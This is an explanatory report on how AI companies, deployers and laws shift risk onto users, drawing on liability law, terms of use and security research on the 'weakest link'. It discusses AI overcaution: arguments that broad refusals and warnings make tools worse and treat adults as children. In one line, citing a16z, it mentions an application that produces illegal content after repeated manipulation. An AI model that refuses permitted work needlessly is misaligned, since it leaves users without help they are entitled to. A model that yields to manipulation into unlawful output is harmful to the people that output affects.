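# Shifting AI Risk onto Users: Lessons from the "Weakest Link" Debate in Security and Safety

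## What it means to shift AI risk onto users

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), employers that adopt it and legislatures that regulate it all rely on users to help keep it safe. Users check a chatbot's answers, approve a software agent's next step, follow terms of use, and often bear the loss when something goes wrong. Shifting AI risk onto users means leaving them with work, blame or costs that a company or an employer could have taken on. Security and safety researchers have argued about this kind of shift for decades.

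In an invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website, using a language model from an AI company. A father asks it how much liquid paracetamol to give his three-year-old daughter. The assistant replies with a dose that would suit a much weaker syrup than the one in his cupboard. A line in small grey type under the reply reads, "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." He gives her the dose without reading the label on the bottle, and she spends two nights in hospital.

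The AI company is the developer, the company that builds an AI model or product. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use for its staff or customers. The father is the user, the individual who operates the product, and a pharmacist typing the same question at work would also be a user. The daughter is a third party, someone harmed by an AI system she never used. The subject of a deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person, is also a third party. Someone who opens ChatGPT at home deals directly with its developer, so there is no deployer.

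### Duty, blame and liability

Asking who is responsible for the overdose can mean asking who had a duty to prevent it, who is morally to blame for it, or who is legally liable to pay for the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same distinctions, which it takes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and adds a further sense of responsibility, simply having been a cause. It defines a cause as a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The model's error, the pharmacy's decision to let the assistant answer dosing questions, and the father's failure to read the label all meet this definition. Causation is a precondition of both blame and liability, but it rules out hardly anyone in this case.

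Porter and colleagues argue that a duty makes sense if it is clear, suits the context, is within the person's abilities and does not conflict with that person's other duties. "Check important information" is unclear because the father has to guess what counts as important and what to check it against. It does better on ability, since he had the bottle in his hand.

To deserve blame, a person must also have had a real choice, been able to foresee the result, and fallen short of a standard of care that others could expect. The father may deserve some blame, though he had asked a pharmacy and had some reason to trust the answer. A pharmacy chain that knew its assistant mixed up syrup strengths would deserve more.

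A company may be legally liable even if nobody there deserves blame, and a person who does deserve blame may never have to pay. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. But a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, and an employer can be liable for a wrong an employee committed.

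Much of the law has yet to settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that senior figures around the US administration now prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, while legal experts see few precedents on who pays for damage done by an AI agent. Public opinion on who should address AI risks is also unclear. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 people in the United States who should address the risks of generative AI, and many named users and the public as well as government and industry. An earlier American survey they cite found that people assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations.

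### Five channels

Risk reaches users through terms of use, warnings, settings and approval prompts, assigned oversight roles, and statutes that limit what a company has to pay. Some of these give users a task, some leave them with a financial cost, and some do both.

Terms of use give users both a duty to check AI output and the risk of relying on it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January, a user "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" before relying on it or sharing it. The user also accepts that any use of the output is "at your sole risk", and OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have separate terms. Courts may not enforce all of these clauses, and OpenAI concedes in the same document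 that some countries and states would not.

OpenAI is typical in this. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used 59 questions to assess the November 2025 consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. All six providers made the user solely responsible for outputs, and liable for them if a third party complained. None explained how a user could control what the model produced. Pandit and colleagues object that the user controls only the request, while the output also depends on the company's model and its hidden instructions to that model. This objection is a good one when the problem is the output itself, but it is weaker when the problem is what the user does with the output, because someone who asks for a defamatory article and then publishes it has controlled the publishing.

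A contract normally binds only the people who made it, and the daughter in the invented case agreed to nothing. Companies can still pass on the cost of her claim through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individual users promise to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims arising from their use of the service, while OpenAI asks this only of businesses and organisations. If the father had made such a promise, he could have to pay for a lawsuit brought on his daughter's behalf. Developers shift risk to deployers in a similar way. A company that signs OpenAI's *Business Terms* becomes "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", which gives it a motive to pass that risk on to its own staff and customers.

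Warnings take effect at the moment of use and assign a task without needing anyone's agreement. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) cite the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" and a notice in the companion app Replika that the AI "is not equipped to give advice". They think such notices move the burden of checking onto users while leaving the misleading design unchanged. That seems right, but users who don't know that a tool makes mistakes cannot decide how much to check, and Maitra and colleagues concede that the notices are not senseless. A warning also does not necessarily settle who is liable. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves", as the security technologist Bruce Schneier recounts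 in *AI and Liability* (2026).

The company chooses the default settings, which apply until the user finds and changes them. Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six providers claimed the right to train models on users' conversations unless the user opted out. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic trains on conversations that the user has rated or that its safety systems have flagged.

AI agents are a newer kind of product that can edit files, send messages or buy things as well as answer questions. An approval prompt asks the user to allow the agent's next action, and a user who clicks to allow it has authorised an action that the software proposed. Anthropic makes users responsible for "all Actions" that the service takes on their behalf, even though it also has them acknowledge that those actions may contain errors or fail to "operate as you intended".

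Employers that adopt an AI system often appoint a human in the loop to review or approve what it does, such as a doctor who must confirm an AI treatment recommendation. Unlike the father, the doctor may have had no say in whether to use the tool. Porter and colleagues warn that such a person can become a "liability sink", absorbing the whole legal cost of a faulty system because the nearest human is often the easiest one to sue. The researcher Madeleine Elish named the moral counterpart the "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI practice with past disasters and presents this habit of pushing responsibility down to operators as a lesson that AI companies have yet to learn from Chernobyl and the crash of Air France flight 447.

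Statutes that limit liability shift risk without giving users a new task. They remove someone who might have had to pay for a loss, so the loss stays with the person who suffered it or falls on whoever can still be sued. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars courts from holding a company liable because another person used its AI system in a way that the state's AI law prohibits. This protection applies only to penalty actions by the state attorney general under that law and is not a general shield against lawsuits from injured people.

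Other proposals go further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes a bill to free developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, subject to further conditions. OpenAI backed it, and experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. In March the White House proposed that no state should hold a developer responsible for "third parties' unlawful use" of its models, where "third parties" means the people who use a model, not its victims. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, points out that design and user input together produce the output of generative AI, so nobody can cleanly separate a developer's design from a user's conduct. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October on a bill from Representative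 Lori Trahan that would instead make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

### Where "the weakest link" comes from

People who defend leaving such tasks with users often cite an old saying from computer security, that users are the weakest link. *In Defence of the Human Factor* (Mc Mahon, 2020) traces the saying's modern use to two books. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), Schneier argued that even a flawless computer with strong cryptography would be insecure, because it would eventually have to deal with a user. The former hacker Kevin Mitnick and his co-author William Simon said much the same in 2002. *Why Do We Need It?*, by Sasse and Flechais, reports that Mitnick hardly ever cracked a password, because it was easier to trick people into revealing it.

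Schneier was even blunter in *The Human Factor*, a chapter of the same book, where he recalls telling clients that the mathematics was impeccable and "the people are abysmal". In *Security Design* (Schneier, 2016), his advice was to stop trying to fix the user. The phrase "weakest link" remained in use after his emphasis changed, and IT Brew's *Why some cybersecurity professionals are sick of hearing that humans are the weakest link* (2025) calls it "overused, yet still a classic".

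The phrase "weakest link" combines three claims. One is that most security incidents involve something a person did, such as clicking a malicious link. The textbook chapter *Psychology and Usability* supports a weaker version, that many real attacks exploit psychology. The share of incidents depends on whose actions are counted. As Mc Mahon observes, people who use the phrase mean end users, not the engineers who built the rest of the system, although a programmer's mistake is also a human act.

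Another claim, about structure, is that a system is only as secure as its least secure part. This is true of a chain, where one broken link is enough, and reasonably accurate when an attacker can choose where to strike. It fits poorly when safeguards back one another up. The overdose required failures by the model, the pharmacy and the father. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, one question in a thousand would end in an overdose. Halving any one of the three failure rates would halve the harm, so this calculation gives no reason to start with the father.

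The user is not obviously the weakest part, either. Mc Mahon notes that Apple issued about 20 security updates for its phone software in 2019, and asks whether anyone would blame drivers for accidents if cars needed repair every fortnight. The comparison is suggestive, but a count of updates measures the faults a company found and fixed, which is not quite the same as how weak its software is.

The remaining claim is that users should be trained, policed, and blamed when they fail. It follows from the other two claims only if we add that users can do what the rules ask, and that training or discipline would prevent more harm for the money than changing the product. Blaming a particular user also assumes that this user had a real choice and could foresee what would happen. An engineer who finds a weak part usually reduces the load on it, so the other two claims can just as well support giving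 users less to do. Sasse and Flechais remark that people often attribute security failures to careless users when the tools are too complex for many of them. This line of criticism goes back to Anne Adams and Angela Sasse's 1999 study of passwords at work.

Sometimes the extra premises hold. A lawyer who files a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot made up could have checked them, and had a professional duty to do so. Maitra and colleagues, who oppose most burden-shifting, agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers for this.

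The three main positions disagree about how often the premises hold. Defenders of user responsibility think that adults who choose a powerful tool should answer for what they do with it; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that his company wants to "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Critics from security and safety research reply that users' mistakes mostly reflect the tools and organisations around them, so blaming users does not fix the causes. The third position is that whoever has the most power to prevent a harm has the duty to prevent it. For malfunctions of general-purpose AI, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) assigns that duty to developers and deployers, because lay users can seldom spot the fault.

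## The case for holding users responsible

In *We shouldn't blame AI for the stupid things that people do*, the journalist Mathew Ingram compares AI to a hammer, which can build a house or kill someone, and asks readers to "blame the doer, not the tool". He applies this both to people who make racist videos with AI and to people who repeat financial figures that a chatbot invented. The comparison fits the videos, because the tool did what its user wanted, but it fits the invented figures badly, because the user wanted true ones and the chatbot failed, like a defective hammer whose head flies off. Ingram also allows that an intermediary may deserve blame if it could have anticipated the outcome, and chatbot developers know that their products make things up.

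Five arguments give the position firmer support than the hammer does.

### Only the user knows what the output is for

The first argument takes its main premises from *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Whether an output does harm usually depends on its context, which the model usually lacks, so a model cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Defenders of user responsibility add that the user does know the context, and conclude that the user should be responsible for how the model is used.

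*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a model often lacks the context to judge a user's intent. Its main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The message may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, while the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to help with phishing would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Someone running a disinformation campaign can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. The essay concedes that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge intent better, but argues that such access would create new security risks. Some people now connect AI agents to their email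 and files anyway, and the premise about missing context is weaker for those products.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that users should be held responsible. They want the main defences against misuse to sit "downstream" of the model, where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners, browser protections and, last on their list, security training for users. Most of these defences are the job of email providers and browser makers. For accidents, they give deployers and developers the primary responsibility. They also exclude from their argument the harm that comes from relying on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. The paracetamol overdose is this kind of harm, so their argument does not make the father responsible for it.

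Even for misuse, the argument has limits. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the newsletter essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose. A developer that runs its own model may also have information that the model lacks, because it can review hundreds of past requests from one account. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a far easier technical problem" than building safety into the model.

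"Context" also covers the purpose of a use and its setting. Often only the user knows the purpose, but the deployer usually knows the setting at least as well. The pharmacy chain knew that parents would ask its assistant about doses. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relies on this kind of knowledge in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024). His leading example of a "user" who can prevent violations more cheaply than the developer is a securities firm with its own compliance team, which this report would call a deployer. He extends the point to private investors, because legal advice about one known activity costs less than a programme to prevent every possible violation. That is plausible for an investor who suspects that a trade may be illegal, but much less so for one who does not suspect this.

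So the argument gives a good reason to blame people who deliberately misuse AI and to hold them liable for the harm. It gives little reason to rely on them for prevention, since a fraudster who knows his purpose won't stop himself. When nobody meant harm, it supports holding the deployer responsible at least as often as the user.

### Nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe for every use

In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Jeremy Howard (2024), an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, objected in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* on behalf of people who build general-purpose tools. He argues that a model resembles a word processor or a web browser, whose creator "can not ensure that a model is never used to do something harmful", and that if creators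 are liable for such uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make these tools. He thinks this would reduce safety as well as competition, because fewer outsiders could examine the models and a few companies would become single points of failure. He concludes that the law should regulate uses of AI, not its development.

Andrew Ng, another AI researcher and entrepreneur, made the same case in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He warned that the bill might make a developer liable if someone used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage, and he thought no developer could rule out such misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

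Howard's first premise is true, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. Carmakers cannot prevent every crash either, yet they are still liable for defective brakes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wants the liability rules for cars and power tools to apply to AI. It points out that developers alone control a model's design, training data and testing. Its model bill covers only frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, which partly addresses Howard's worry about small companies. The institute adds that developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can neither test nor fix the underlying model. If that is right, sparing developers from liability also harms small companies somewhat.

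Liability also need not stop anyone from building a tool. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* makes this point with a steam railway whose trains throw sparks beside a farmer's field. A railway that must pay for burnt crops can keep running its trains if they earn more than the fires cost. But a small developer may not survive one very large claim, however useful its product is on average. This supports Howard's second premise, though it could equally be a reason for insurance or a cap on damages.

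The argument is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them later. One could reply that these developers chose to give up that control, and should think harder before releasing a model. People disagree about whether giving up control reduces or increases a developer's responsibility. The comparison with word processors does not settle this, because some models can do much more damage.

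Howard would instead regulate AI at the point of use, in fields where it could do the most harm, such as medicine, criminal justice and essential infrastructure. Most of the new duties would fall on the hospitals, courts and power companies that use it, and few on individuals such as patients or nurses. Howard's argument against making developers liable for everything still holds, but it does not show that individual users should be liable instead.

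### Adults may take their own risks

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeals to freedom. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) says the company's internal slogan is "Treat our adult users like adults". He writes that ChatGPT should not by default explain how to commit suicide, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. The next month, after critics attacked a plan to allow erotica, he posted that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

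Altman does not explain how freedom leads to responsibility, but the missing argument is easy to fill in. Adults have a right to take risks with their own lives. A company that must answer for everything its users do has to watch them and refuse whatever looks risky. That would reduce adults' freedom and privacy, so the company should not have to answer for everything they do.

OpenAI still monitors its users. Altman says that automated systems look for serious misuse, and that staff may review the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. Treating adults as adults also requires knowing who is an adult. OpenAI chose to estimate a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, to assume they are under 18 if in doubt, and in some places to ask for identification, which Altman calls "a privacy compromise for adults".

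The investor Mark Cuban doubted that the age checks would work well enough, and said nobody yet knew how addictive such chatbots could be. OpenAI shelved the erotica plan indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). A spokesperson told reporters that the company still believed in the principle (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*), but it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). This matters for the argument because adults can hardly accept a risk that nobody can yet describe to them.

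A more basic problem is that many AI harms fall on people who never accepted the risk. An unhappy user can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, but third parties have no such leverage, according to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Developers, deployers and users all keep the benefits of an AI system and leave others to bear much of the harm. Altman's principle accounts for these third parties, since it extends freedom only as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". The father in the pharmacy case was free to risk his own health, but his daughter received the dose.

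Accepting a risk also doesn't mean accepting a defect, just as a climber who accepts that she may fall has not accepted a rope with a hidden flaw. A company that is responsible only for its product's design, and not for every use of it, has much less reason to read its users' conversations. The argument from freedom is therefore strong for lawful uses by informed adults who mainly endanger themselves. In those cases, it counts against refusals and warnings that treat every user as a child.

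### People who bear a loss take more care

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss, and they have found some evidence of it in accidents involving small aircraft. By the same argument, if AI companies compensate users for every bad result, users will check the AI's output less, and more harm will follow.

Suppose that checking an answer takes £5 worth of a user's time and removes a 1 in 100 chance of losing £1,000. The check saves £10 on average, so it is worth the time if the user bears the whole loss. If the company refunds 60 per cent of any loss, checking saves the user only £4 on average, leaving no financial reason to do it.

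Solowey comes close to this argument in The Regulatory Review. He objects to a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent it. He argues that regulators and injured investors would rather pursue a rich AI company than the actual wrongdoer, so AI companies would "regularly pick up the tab" for other people's violations. If he is right about whom they would pursue, wrongdoers would have less to fear.

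But companies respond to incentives too. If a developer could remove the same risk for £5 an answer but users bear all the losses, the developer has no financial reason to do it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how competing companies in the steamboat, mining, meatpacking and other industries neglected safety because they could leave the costs to other people. Customers and workers found it hard to judge how safe a product or workplace was. In their account, these races to the bottom ended when regulation made the companies bear those costs. Moral hazard doesn't favour developers over users, because it is a reason to leave everyone with some of the cost of their own carelessness.

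Moral hazard also matters less when the possible loss is an injury. The father already had a strong reason to get the dose right, and a promise of compensation would hardly have made him careless about his daughter, but he had no sign that this answer was wrong. Moral hazard is a more serious worry when the possible loss is money or the harm would fall on strangers.

Rules also don't change behaviour if nobody enforces them. Developers' terms of use forbid misuse, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives many examples of people repeatedly breaking such terms. Users who expect no consequences have little more reason to take care than users whose losses someone else covers.

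### Some users are careless

The last argument underlies the phrase "weakest link". In *People in Security*, a defence of the phrase written for security professionals, Bruce Hallas starts from the fact that many security rules depend on employees choosing to follow them.

Employers train their staff, explain the consequences and ask them to confirm that they will comply, but some staff still don't. Hallas concludes that if weakness is measured by how often people make risky choices, "then people are, without doubt, the weakest link".

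Hallas explains those choices by arguing that people who are overloaded and under stress fall back on quick, partly unconscious shortcuts, because careful thought takes effort. He rejects the assumption that people who receive information will weigh it up and act on it. If people often break a rule without consciously deciding to, more instructions will not help much, and blaming them for being a weak link is harder to justify. Wendy Nather, who wrote the opposing half of the same article, says people reuse weak passwords because nobody can memorise dozens of strong ones, and she blames the design that requires it.

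Makers can also plan for predictable carelessness. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* states that leaving users to avoid errors will "always, predictably, result in errors", and that some users of any widely available product will misuse it on purpose.

Still, some people know the risk, have the means to check and do not bother. *Beyond the prompt* (Benhammou, 2025) offers a way to separate them from other users by dividing users' part in AI failures into intent, responsibility and influence. Intent separates someone who unknowingly passes on a chatbot's mistake from someone who uses the chatbot to make propaganda. For an individual, responsibility mainly concerns accepting output without understanding what the system can do. Influence is users' effect on the models themselves, for example when a developer trains a model on their ratings.

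Benhammou also surveyed users and received 35 usable responses. All but one respondent knew that chatbots make things up, yet four admitted to having shared AI content without checking it thoroughly, and four more were unsure or would not say. Seven had deliberately generated false content and five had deliberately spread some. The sample was small and highly educated, and Benhammou calls the survey exploratory. Respondents may also have underreported their carelessness, and some of the seven who generated false content may have been writing satire or testing the tool. The survey cannot show how common carelessness is, but it suggests that knowing chatbots make errors does not lead everyone to check.

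Intent is the strongest of the three grounds for holding a user responsible, and influence is the weakest. Thirteen of the 35 people did not know that inaccurate feedback could affect a model, and the developer decides which feedback to train on. Benhammou herself asks whether it is fair to hold users accountable for every prompt when they cannot verify their own influence. The argument from carelessness holds for users who knew of a specific risk and could easily have checked, such as the lawyers who cited invented court decisions in their filings, but it does not justify treating users in general as the problem.

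### A presumption against the user

The technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has turned much of this case into a proposed legal rule. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* recommends a "rebuttable presumption of user liability for prompted outputs". A court would assume that the user is liable for what the AI produced at their request, unless someone suing the developer showed otherwise. The firm's example of an exception is a developer who intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing. It also accepts that medicine, mental health and children may need special rules.

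This is milder than the White House's March proposal, which has no such exception for developers at fault in Tran's account of it.

a16z takes on the obvious objection, that developers can redesign a model and users cannot. It agrees that developers are better placed to make such changes, but argues that many of the changes would be too broad. Its example is an application that refuses to produce illegal content but gives in to repeated manipulation. To bring that risk close to zero, the provider might have to refuse whole categories of requests or make its answers more generic, and everyone else would get a worse tool. That is a fair point against demanding near-zero risk. It has less force against a rule that asks only for reasonable precautions, and a16z itself favours a test under which the injured person must show that a safer design existed whose benefits outweighed its costs.

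The firm has a financial interest in the outcome. That doesn't make its arguments wrong, but the rule favours developers more than those arguments justify. The firm's stated reason for the rule concerns people who use AI to break the law or generate unlawful content. "Prompted outputs" is a much wider category. Taken literally, it would include the answer to the father's question about paracetamol, unless a special rule for medicine exempted him.

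a16z also expects the presumption to let developers win many cases at the motion to dismiss, before the two sides exchange evidence. It sees this as a benefit because start-ups cannot afford long trials. But an injured person often needs the developer's internal records to show that the developer was at fault, so a court might dismiss the case before that person could get the records needed to invoke the exception.

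a16z would also have each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a court put 70 per cent of the fault on a user with no money and 30 per cent on the developer, the victim would recover 30 per cent. In the discussion of *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, one contributor proposes the opposite for products that let people do far more damage than they could ever pay for. The seller would cover what the user could not, and would have to know its customers and insure the rest of the world against them.

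## Why security researchers reject blaming users

The argument from carelessness assumes that people could follow security rules if they tried harder. The computer scientist Angela Sasse could test this assumption in the late 1990s, when a group at BT, the British telecoms company, asked her to find out "why these stupid users can't remember their passwords", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?* BT's accountants had pushed for the study because the help desk that reset forgotten passwords was becoming extremely expensive.

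Sasse and Anne Adams published their answer, "Users Are Not the Enemy", in 1999. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001) recall in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”* that many users knew so little about security that they formed their own, often wildly inaccurate, ideas of the threats. But users had little training or support, and the rules often required things they could not do or that got in the way of their work. Some users were also careless because of what they saw around them, since guarding a password seemed pointless if anyone could walk into the building.

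### How password rules backfired

The 2001 paper reports further research, again mostly at BT. The research combined a questionnaire answered by 144 employees, six months of help-desk logs, 17 long interviews and the login records of 32 students. The employees had 16 passwords each on average. Typical policies required a different random-looking mix of characters for each system, and required employees to change every password regularly and never write any down.

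Human memory copes badly with multiple passwords and forced changes. People who failed to log in had usually got the password slightly wrong, or typed an old one or one for another system, because similar memories interfere with each other and nobody can forget on demand. After a compulsory change, memory of the old password interferes with recall of the new one. The interviews suggested that people chose more guessable passwords after repeated changes, which would mean the rule was weakening the passwords it was meant to strengthen. However, this evidence came from only 17 people, and nobody had yet tested the effect systematically.

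In one of the paper's invented cases, an aircraft designer needs six systems, each with its own strong password that changes every month. She follows the rule against writing passwords down. Working on a Sunday, she can't recall one or find anyone to help, so she misses a deadline and her boss reprimands her. After that she breaks the rule and keeps her passwords on a note under her mouse mat, where an industrial spy working as a cleaner finds them.

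BT's security staff blamed the rising number of password resets on a few "repeat offenders", defined as people needing six or more resets a month. But everyone else accounted for 91.7 per cent of the resets in the logs. Sasse and colleagues conclude that more than 90 per cent of users could not cope, which does not follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not of users. It does show that disciplining the repeat offenders would have left most of the problem in place.

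The paper still holds users partly responsible. It recommends that employers first make the rules workable, then explain why they matter, and then punish insecure behaviour whether or not it led to a break-in. This is fairer than punishing only the people involved in a break-in, since many of their colleagues may have done the same thing without consequences.

Official advice eventually changed too. In 2015, new British government guidance recommended dropping password complexity requirements and frequent password changes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which began work the following year, adopted that advice, and the American standards agency gave the same advice. The person who originally wrote the American rules publicly apologised in 2017 for making users' lives unnecessarily difficult.

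### What a minute of attention costs

Adams and Sasse thought that users misunderstood the risks. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who ignore security advice are often making a sound economic decision, even if they never calculate the costs and benefits. By his test, following a piece of advice is worthwhile only if the effort costs less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of falling victim to an attack and H is what the attack costs a victim. He thought security experts usually checked only that the advice did some good.

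He applied the test to the advice to check web addresses carefully to avoid phishing sites. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes, so advice that takes each person longer than that per year costs more than it could save. If everyone spent a minute a day on it, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses.

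The result is similar if victims mainly lose time. Herley used an estimate that 0.37 per cent of users fall for phishing each year and assumed each victim spends ten hours sorting it out. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year, compared with 365 minutes for the daily check.

Certificate warnings did even worse. Browsers show them when a website's certificate, the file used to verify its identity, is out of date or otherwise invalid. Herley knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so practically every warning users saw was a false alarm.

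The advice also kept accumulating, and a user who wanted to do everything right would not have known where to start. An American government list ran to 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Infosecurity Magazine reports that when Sasse asked 250 experts for their top three tips, they gave 152 different ones.

Part of Herley's case applies the moral hazard argument from the previous section to users, which is awkward for critics of user responsibility. American banks refunded most fraud losses. Federal rules capped customers' liability at $50 if they reported the loss within two days of discovering it, even if they had written their PIN on the card. Herley concludes that customers had little reason to make more effort. But phishing still cost only 33 cents per user by his figures, and the banks that paid had good reason to improve their defences.

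His calculation has weaknesses. He counts only the losses that remain even though millions of people take some care, so he understates what would happen if everybody stopped. His figures are also old. At the wage Herley assumes, spending a minute a day on security would be worthwhile if it saved the average user about $88 a year, and *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited*, an article for computing professionals, reports that losses from attacks on people have been rising. Herley himself says that much security advice, perhaps most of it, is beneficial, but he objects to treating users' time as free.

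A more serious limit is that an average over individual bank customers does not describe an employee whose mistake could expose a whole company. The harm from one click may be thousands of times greater than the employee's own loss.

### When one mistake is enough

How much one person's care matters depends on how everyone's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared goods that depend on the sum of people's contributions with goods that depend on the smallest or the largest contribution. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this to computer systems and illustrated it with the defence of a city. The sum matters if the wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work, the minimum matters if the wall is only as good as its lowest point, and the maximum matters if the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

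In Varian's model, each person chooses an effort x to maximise v × P(F) − c × x, where v is the value they place on a working system, c is the cost of each unit of effort, P(F) is the chance that the system works, and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. When F is the sum or the maximum, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost (v/c) does all the work, and F is lower than would be best for the group. When F is the minimum, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

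Talk of weakest links tends to obscure that people can have good reason to take enough care when security depends on the least careful person. If a company's employees are all alike and security depends on their total care, one employee's extra care benefits everyone but takes effort only from her, so she does too little. If security instead depends on the least careful employee, extra care helps only when everyone takes it. Everyone then shares both the effort and the benefit, so what is worthwhile for one employee is worthwhile for the group. Varian shows that, in the best stable outcome, these employees choose exactly the right amount of care. Hirshleifer likewise found that people's tendency to contribute too little is milder under the weakest-link rule.

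So in systems that really do resemble a chain, the main problem may be differences between people rather than a general habit of shirking. The least careful person may be a recruiter who opens attachments from strangers all day and for whom caution takes a lot of effort, or someone with little stake in the company. Making caution easier would help the recruiter, but another lecture on phishing probably wouldn't.

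The right liability rule also differs. Varian shows that when security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, it works to charge the losses to the person who can reduce the risk most cheaply. When security depends on the lowest effort, this generally fails because one person's effort achieves nothing without the others'. A court should instead set a standard of care and charge the losses to whoever fell below it.

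Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join. A simpler calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each of n employees independently has a chance p of clicking a malicious link, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 employees and a 2 per cent chance each, the chance that nobody clicks is about two in a billion. If training reduced each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, a far bigger improvement than controlled trials of phishing training have found, the chance of at least one click would still be about 63 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require each employee's chance to be about 1 in 100,000.

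Clicks aren't independent, because a convincing email fools many people at once and a clumsy one may fool nobody. This makes it somewhat more likely that a given email gets no clicks, but the attacker can send a better one next week. If a single click is enough for a breach, no realistic amount of care will prevent a breach for long, so the company needs a system that stays secure when someone clicks.

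### Systems that survive a click

Schneier's 2016 essay argues for fixing security design instead of users. Every few years, he writes, researchers scatter USB sticks around an organisation, count how many people plug one in, and call for more training. He asks why plugging in a stick should be able to infect a computer at all. He similarly complains that the industry spent two decades teaching people that links are for clicking, then tried to train them not to click because of phishing.

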